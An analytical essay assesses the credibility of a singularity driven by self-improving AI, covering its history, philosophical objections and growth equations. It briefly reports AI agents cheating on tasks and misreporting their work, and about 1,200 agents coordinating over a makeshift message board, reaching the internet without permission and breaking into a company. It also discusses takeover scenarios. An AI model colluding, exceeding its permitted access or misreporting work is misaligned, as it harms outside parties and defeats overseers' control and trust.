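# Is a technological singularity driven by self-improving AI credible?

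## What the singularity claim says

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. It is usually expected to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The supposed end point is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

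The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where, in a growth model, it means a point at which a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. Exponential growth has no such point, because something that doubles every year keeps getting larger but stays finite. A singularity requires the doublings to come ever closer together. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. People who predict a technological singularity seldom mean this literally, so the argument that nothing grows to infinity does little to weaken their case.

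### Several ideas under one word

The mathematician John von Neumann remarked in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and notes that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

The idea of superhuman machines entered the singularity claim with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that human survival depends on the early construction of a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine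 would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that guess has held up well. He also added a condition that people often omit when they quote him, that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's idea of runaway intelligence but emphasized its unpredictability. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", after which people could no more foresee events than animals can foresee human affairs. AI was one of his four routes to it. In the others, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. His singularity could therefore happen without a self-improving machine, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a pure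 AI.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) derives the singularity from a general law of history under which the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He writes that growth stays finite but becomes steep enough to look vertical to an unenhanced human. He also expects people to merge with their machines, so that nobody is left behind except by choice.

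Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, found the resulting confusion irritating. In an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog, he sorted views of the singularity into schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth curves, and forecasters can therefore date new inventions | Kurzweil, among others |
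| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the year 2099 is predicting the actions of minds that Vinge says no human can predict. They are also assuming that those minds will not speed up progress.

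Yudkowsky has long worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit formerly called the Singularity Institute. When it still had that name, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that its aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Today's dispute is almost entirely about the intelligence explosion, a term with no settled meaning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a mathematical singularity, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A 2023 survey of machine-learning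 researchers, quoted in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), described it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress in general more than ten times faster within five years.

If an AI company packed five years of AI progress into six months and then stalled, that would count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'. Whether it met the survey's test would depend on what had happened in the rest of technology. Chan and colleagues' definition is the one worth keeping, because people could check it against events and it does not depend on whether progress can become infinite.

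### How developers build and improve an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a vast collection of adjustable numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers write a training program to set these numbers rather than choosing them by hand. The program processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The computing power used in this process is called training compute.

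Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a further stage of training, which is behind many recent gains in mathematics and coding. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. Running the finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute.

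A developer who wants a better model can use more training compute, find better data, or find better algorithms, which are methods for turning compute and data into ability. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its training compute and triples its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute.

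Better recipes come mostly from trial and error. Researchers think of a change, write the code, train small models with and without it, and bet that what helped at small scale will help at large scale. These experiments need the same chips as everything else. The final training run can last three months or more.

AI could plausibly take over much of this work. It already writes code and runs experiments, and it can generate practice problems and training data, propose ideas and help decide what to try next. It can also help design chips, but somebody has to build the factories that make them. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Forethought expects the software loop to be automated first and run fastest, and the chip production loop to be automated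 last and run slowest. Most of the present argument is about software alone, because a company can use a better model for research almost at once.

Self-improving AI excites people because it could greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that once models do AI research at expert level for about what today's models cost to run, one leading developer's existing chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Millions of researchers might not achieve much more, however, because of bottlenecks, which are inputs that limit progress however much the other inputs grow. If every idea needs a large experiment and the chips are all busy, extra researchers have to wait.

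Early writers pictured a more self-contained process. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called it seed AI, an AI designed to understand and modify itself. *Seed AI*, an entry on the website LessWrong, describes the simplest version, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Yudkowsky expected something new because human culture accelerated while the brains producing it stayed the same, whereas each gain in a seed AI would also improve the system making the gains. He still expected programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages. He later called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

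A language model cannot improve itself much by editing source code, because its abilities lie in the numbers that training produced. A better training program helps only once somebody trains a model with it. So today's self-improvement loop involves a whole company. Models write code and run tests, staff choose among the results, a data centre spends months training a successor, and the successor joins the work. Developers can shorten the cycle by training an existing model further, though how much improvement that can bring is unclear. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and the best answer seems to be the company, with its chips, data and people. This loop is slower than the one once imagined, in which a program rewrites its own code, and it can stall at more points. But it does not require a program that understands its own workings, which nobody has managed to build.

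Writers use "recursive self-improvement" just as loosely. Cunningham and colleagues found that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost all technology, while others require full automation. The loop in which AI systems help build their successors falls between these definitions, and it can exist without being explosive.

### Five claims, each needing its own evidence

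People often accept or reject the singularity as a package. It contains at least five claims:

1. AI has advanced a great deal.
2. AI speeds up AI research.
3. The speed-up becomes self-sustaining.
4. It quickly yields superintelligence.
5. The result is catastrophic unless someone stops it.

Claim 1 is hard to dispute in December 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that develop them, and that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. In 2023, the best systems managed tasks of a few seconds. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 failed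 some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

Two measures of such progress recur in the debate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many AI benchmarks into a single score so that people can compare models over time.

Testing claim 2 requires measuring uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises the speed or value of a person's work, and its effect on the pace of the whole laboratory. Neither of the yardsticks above does this, because a model can do very well on tests and still save researchers little time if its work is slow to check or if coding was never what held them up. The most direct evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that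 evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment estimates that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Claim 3 is about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This goes further than a large speed-up, which could be a one-off. Computer chips show that a feedback loop does not always produce self-sustaining acceleration. Better chips have long run better chip-design software, yet the industry has needed ever more researchers to keep up its rate of progress.

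Economists express the difference using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself when making algorithms 1% better speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, counting all the ways better algorithms help. Yudkowsky's condition has the same form, since it requires each improvement to trigger more than one other.

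For the case where AI does all the research, many authors use the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

Claim 4 adds that capabilities improve quickly, reach superintelligence and do so across many domains. A loop can accelerate for a while and then hit a bottleneck well short of superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues also separate "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI training, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy relies on, and the broad ones may not keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano as thinking that a runaway is possible but that a slow ramp-up is more likely, with AI gradually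 becoming more useful to AI research. Someone with that view could accept claims 1 to 3 and still reject the word "quickly" in claim 4.

Kurzweil expected machines to far exceed human ability and was optimistic about it, which shows that claim 5 does not follow from claim 4. Whether claim 4 would lead to claim 5 depends largely on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Existing systems give some cause for worry. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This was a serious failure of control, but far less severe than human extinction, which they treat as the extreme end of a range of outcomes.

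Claim 5 does not strictly need claim 3, although the ladder can suggest that it does. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that AI smarter than humans could threaten human existence whether or not it came from rapid self-improvement, which would mainly leave less time to respond. The words "unless someone stops it" also imply that stopping it is possible. Vinge, who listed human extinction among the possible results, thought it was not, because each advance gave such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

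## The argument that machines would design better machines, and the objections to it

The claim that AI progress would come to sustain its own acceleration is much older than any measurement of it. Good made the case in a few lines in 1965, and most of what people have written since either repairs those lines or attacks them. With the unstated steps written in, his argument goes like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
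2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine will therefore be able to design better machines than people can.
4. (Unstated) Each gain in intelligence buys at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence, over many generations.
5. (Unstated) Somebody, human or machine, keeps using that ability.
6. Intelligence therefore explodes and leaves humans far behind.

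Steps 1 to 3 yield only one better machine, but the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow needs a long series of them. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) shows how such a series could fail to produce an explosion. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence lets the next generation gain only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. If every generation gains the full 10%, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at generation 49.

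Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he repeats a parody, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences, that shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit anyway. Good's argument has the same form, so it must rely on some fact about AI design that doesn't hold for teaching.

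### Attempts to supply the missing premise

Chalmers gave the argument its standard form. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He adds the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, resource shortages and decisions to stop. He thought a decision to stop was the most likely of these.

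The step from AI to AI+ rests on the assumption that people can usually improve a method that already works. Chalmers notes that ordinary reproduction produces human-level minds but doesn't obviously improve with effort, whereas he expected machine learning to be extendible. His expectation has held up, since today's models come from machine learning and developers have kept extending it.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, but the thesis has to hold only for some type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. Any ability will do if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it, and Chalmers suggests programming ability. This answers people who deny that "general intelligence" means anything, but it raises the worry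 that programming ability might explode while the ability to do science or make peace stays where it was.

Chalmers offers little support for the thesis itself. He says that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single observation from the dawn of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. He also questions why the gap between Turing and an average person should count as small. Thorstad is right on all three points.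 They remove the thesis's main support and leave it unproven, but they don't show that it is false.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, divided the missing premise into two quantities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Then:

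rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, is close to a definition, but it usefully separates how much work the machines can do from how hard the work is. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in which case intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months.

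Bostrom used Moore's law to argue that improving machine intelligence gets easier, or in his terms, that recalcitrance falls. He asked readers to suppose that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If constant effort produces ever larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling. Thorstad disputes both that effort was constant and that capacity is the same as intelligence. The research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This defeats Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, and with it his reason for expecting growth to infinity. It does not rule out a slower explosion, in which the work gets harder but the workforce grows faster still.

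Thorstad also considers Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He thinks some of them, such as one brilliant software insight, restate the original hope. He finds others plausible but mundane, such as running a system on more hardware or letting it absorb a huge library, and he doubts that reading the whole Library of Congress would suddenly produce a superintelligence. No such sudden jump has happened, but training on enormous amounts of text did produce the present models, so mundane improvements can add up to a great deal.

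*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's fullest statement of his case, introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's team got k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

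Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how soon it can be used to make the next. Yudkowsky expects both to favour an explosion. An AI could improve its own algorithms, or rent or steal computing power, without waiting for new chip factories, and could use each gain immediately to make the next. At present the wait is longer than he imagined, because most gains take effect only after a new training run.

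Yudkowsky's evidence that the return is large comes mostly from evolution. Although natural selection is blind and inefficient, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more hardware or more selection, the later step ought to have taken much longer, or human brains ought to be much larger. Yudkowsky adds that human minds are poor designs by engineering standards, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

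This is a decent argument against a limit just above the human level, but a much weaker one about speed. Yudkowsky grants that a problem's difficulty for evolution almost certainly differs from its difficulty for engineers, and that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over the period, which could hide diminishing returns. He also expected a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to set off an intelligence explosion, with little in between. Today's AI companies don't fit either description well, because their systems do a growing share of the research while people still do the rest.

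### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist with whom he shared a blog, and they debated it again live in 2011. Yudkowsky argued that AI would "go FOOM", by which he meant a local jump in ability, over weeks or hours, that would leave one system far smarter than anything else around.

Hanson objected mainly to the idea that an intelligence explosion would be local. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the scenario, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and its AI quickly pulls ahead. Hanson thinks this misunderstands intelligence, which in his view just means being good at many mental tasks. He argues that this takes thousands of well-made parts, so there is no one place to improve it. In nine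 years as an AI researcher, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference. He compares the scenario to what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined on hearing that "industry" was coming: a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town square with it.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson reads the research on innovation as showing that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. He argues that a team that wants to overtake the world has to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and that if better software makes it easier to write better software, the team's competitors benefit too. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later blog post about these debates, likens the future Hanson expected to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention helped make others possible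 over decades or centuries.

Yudkowsky replied that whether one group pulls far ahead of the others depends on how easily improvements spread between them. No country pulls far ahead of the rest of the world economy, because knowledge crosses borders and poorer countries can easily adopt it, whereas hominids left chimpanzees behind because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He expected AI projects to resemble the hominids, with secretive teams and systems too different to exchange parts. If growth were fast enough, even a rival seven days behind would lose.

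A LessWrong essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, checks the predictions that later events could test and judges that Hanson did slightly better, in part because modern AI came from running old methods with far more computing power. Some readers disputed this, pointing out that today's language models are built on a simple design, the transformer, and that Hanson had admired Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer knowledge by writing it in by hand. Neither man foresaw that the self-improvement loop would run through companies much larger than Hanson's small team but much smaller than the world economy.

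Hanson's objection all but defeats the idea of a basement project that takes over the world in a week, but it doesn't show that change would be slow. Hanson himself once extrapolated from past jumps in growth to predict that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. It now takes about fifteen years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that people predict what a nuclear bomb will do from how bombs work, not by extending a trend.

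Paul Christiano's view lies between the two. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and people will already be using it. The acceleration should therefore show up in ordinary statistics before it becomes extreme. Specifically, he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. People call this a "slow" takeoff, although world output has never grown that fast.

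Yudkowsky answers that growth might stay at something like 5% a year until an AI crosses the critical threshold, and that by then the growth statistics would no longer matter. His own reactor analogy somewhat weakens this answer. Fermi's team drew out the control rod in stages, and at each stage the neutron level rose and settled before the pile went critical, so there can be warning signs before a real threshold. Christiano's argument still allows for an intelligence explosion, but a less sudden one, and anyone who expects his kind of takeoff should also expect to see early signs of it.

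### Reasons to expect the growth to slow

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues against the strong hypothesis that growth will then keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. "Intelligence explosion" can also mean something much weaker, that years of AI progress are compressed into months. Several of his objections work much better against the strong hypothesis than against this one.

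Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Growth as fast as the singularity hypothesis predicts is rare, and where it occurs it tends to level off. In 1960 a famous model projected that the world's population, if it continued on its course, would become infinite by 2026. That year is almost over, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that a few suggestive considerations aren't enough. This is fair, but the evidence needed depends on the size of the claim. A tenfold speed-up lasting a year requires far less evidence than a thousandfold rise in intelligence, so the objection weakens the strong hypothesis far more than the modest one.

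Another objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Research on drugs, crops and computer chips has yielded less over time for the same effort. He anticipates the reply that AI researchers would be cleverer than human ones, and answers that ideas would still get harder to find, whoever did the research.

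The better reply to Thorstad is that self-improving AI would add researchers as research became less productive. Over roughly the decades in which chip research became eighteen times less productive, chips improved by a factor of millions because the industry kept adding people and money. Whether AI would add enough researchers depends on r, the returns to research effort. Thorstad's objection succeeds unless r is above 1, in which case falling productivity would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. He gives no estimate of r for AI software.

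Thorstad's third objection is about bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth. The whole process can then run at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the bottleneck might be a long experiment, construction work or a shortage of electricity. Yudkowsky would answer that an intelligent system, unlike a heap of uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle. Even if it found none, a tenfold speedup would produce five years of progress in six months. But if half the work cannot be sped up, the process can at most double in speed. Bottlenecks therefore rule out infinite growth, but they may or may not prevent a more modest explosion.

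The objection from physical limits is easier to assess. Thorstad describes how chips have run into problems with heat, the cost of factories, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. He infers that any route to better AI will meet similar constraints, and eventually it no doubt will. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature run short of some resource, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits of intelligence. If the limit is far above the human level, we know where growth must stop but very little about how fast it gets there. These constraints also apply mainly to hardware, while the loop that people expect to run first would improve software on chips that companies already own. At most, the constraints would make that loop slow down sooner.

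For the fifth and most interesting objection, Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. Thorstad invites anyone who rejects these measures to name a plausible one that shows exponential improvement.

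Whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. In Elo, the rating system in chess and Go, every additional 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noticed that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. People can also now offer the kind of measure Thorstad asked for, the length of the research tasks that AI can complete, which has gone from seconds to hours or days since 2023. But much of that progress came from rapidly growing computing power, so it doesn't show that progress could sustain itself. Thorstad's objection weakens any argument that infers smarter machines directly from faster chips, but it has little bearing on arguments based on better algorithms, which get more out of the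 same chips.

### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher, disputes the premise that intelligence is something a brain or a program has by itself. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that a mind is intelligent only in relation to particular surroundings. Most of what people can do depends on language, tools, books and other people, and somebody who grew up without these would achieve little, however good their brain. If the surroundings set the limit, a better brain soon stops helping. On this view, civilisations slowly design greater minds through collective work, which no single mind does alone. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, name him among the critics who think that basic constraints or diminishing returns rule out a rapid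 escape from human control.

Several commentators on Chalmers's 2010 article had raised similar objections before Chollet's essay appeared, saying that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that if these are essential to intelligence, people can build them in, by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain. A more straightforward answer is that language models begin with much of the inheritance that Chollet thinks a lone brain would lack. They are trained on a large part of the written record of human culture, and a company can run very many of them at once, each able to use what the others have written.

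An AI can't inherit knowledge that nobody has yet. People add to culture by trying things out in the world, and a chemical reaction or a clinical trial can't be rushed. This defeats the old idea that a program could reach superintelligence in a sealed box by thinking alone. But the loop that runs through an AI company already includes experiments, many of them done on computers. There, the need for experiments only slows progress, and slows it more in biology than in programming. Chollet also observes that science has long built on its own results, yet seems to advance at a fairly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. As with the fishing pond, the reply is that it matters how quickly the workforce can grow.

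James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas accept that an intelligence explosion may be coming but dispute the form it would take. Their 2026 article in *Science* describes the next explosion as a social process involving many interacting minds, whereas Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine". If they are right, the single dominant system that Yudkowsky envisaged looks less likely, and the rules and institutions that connect the minds matter more than he supposed.

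Their account is still compatible with fast growth, because Good's premises don't require the designer to be one machine. A company that runs a million copies of a model, checking and building on one another's work, is a kind of society, and it could satisfy the proportionality thesis as well as a single mind could. It might also do worse, since large groups spend much of their effort on coordination and duplicate one another's work. So the article weakens the case for a takeover by a single system but barely affects the case for acceleration.

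### How large the returns would have to be

Most of these disputes depend on how quickly the gains shrink from one generation to the next. In Chalmers's example, the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, so the machines level off at 1.2 times the starting level. If each gain is instead 90% of the last, they level off at about 2.7 times, which is impressive but hardly a superintelligence. If each gain is 99% of the last, they reach about 17,000 times. Returns still diminish at every step in that case, as Thorstad says they must, but the machines pass 100 times the starting level at generation 65, compared with generation 49 if returns did not diminish.

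The philosophical arguments give no way to decide between 90% and 99%. Chalmers thinks the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on it. Yudkowsky eventually posed the size of the returns as an open problem and asked each side to write down its growth curves so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence.

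## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Economists and forecasters have since drawn growth curves of the kind Yudkowsky asked for. Most of them come from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model can reach the same capability with half the computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. On the right, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how much a higher A speeds up further progress.

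Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportional gain per year, which equals kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises but never reaches it. When p is ½, for instance, A grows only with the square of time. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, every gain in A raises the growth rate, and A follows a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date, called the mathematical singularity.

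A hyperbolic model can be informative even though it must break down before it reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that people find exponential models useful even though they describe only the start of most processes, before something like overcrowding sets in. A hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous rise in capability, because so much of the rise comes near the end.

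### Where the exponent comes from

Anyone can get a singularity by choosing a large enough p, so modellers derive p from an equation for technological progress in general, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort lost when people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work and need time to coordinate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

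The other parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so the growth rate halves when β is 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as deleting duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

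With a fixed human staff, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 for any positive β, so the growth rate of A falls toward zero. Jones explained that technology has kept advancing anyway because it also allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and let C be the computing power that runs it. Twice as efficient an algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the research workforce is

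L = CA

Putting this in place of human labour in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the first equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency (A) enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The same condition can be written in terms of r, the returns to research effort. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Along such a steady path, each doubling of research effort therefore comes with λ/β doublings of efficiency, so r = λ/β. Saying that p is above 1 is the same as saying that λ exceeds β, or that r is above 1. In plainer terms, a doubling of research effort then yields more than a doubling of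 efficiency, which pays for the next doubling of effort with something to spare. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so his r and Tadepalli's are different quantities, although both have their threshold at 1.)

### An example with numbers

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate that would triple it in a year if the rate stayed constant. Suppose also that λ is 1, meaning researchers never duplicate one another's work. A's later growth then depends on β.

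| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent p | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Returns r | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First doubling of A takes | 6.4 months | 7.6 months | 9.0 months |
| Second doubling takes | 4.5 months | 7.6 months | 12.8 months |
| Third doubling takes | 3.2 months | 7.6 months | 18.1 months |
| A after 18 months | 32 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

With β at 0.5, A reaches infinity after about 1.8 years. After about 1.6 years, it is at 100 and growing ten times as fast as at the start, doubling every 23 days. All the growth from 100 to infinity would happen in the last two months or so, when the model clearly no longer describes anything real.

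With β at 1.5, the growth rate halves in about 1.8 years, when A has reached only 4. After ten years, A is about 42 and growing by some 18% a year. At the initial growth rate, A would have passed 59,000 by then.

In these cases, r determines whether the model reaches a mathematical singularity. It is less decisive for an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, where years of progress take months. If β is 0.9, r is about 1.1, and the model still reaches a singularity after about nine years. But growth does not become ten times faster until A has risen by a factor of ten billion, and algorithms may well run out of room for improvement long before that. When r is barely above 1, growth might therefore never accelerate much.

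An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but a few months of very rapid progress could still occur. Suppose that, in the fading case with β at 1.5, automation suddenly multiplies the research workforce by 100. At the old pace, A would have grown by a factor of 243 in five years. With the enlarged workforce, the same growth takes a little over three months, even though the growth rate falls the whole time. Duplicated effort would make the burst slower, since λ is surely below 1 for a jump that large.

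### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. If instead

dA/dt = A log A

then the growth rate is log A, which rises for ever, yet A is finite at every date. To tell such cases apart, one adds up the time that A needs for each small step upwards. There is a singularity only if the total time for all the steps, up to infinity, is finite. For A log A it isn't.

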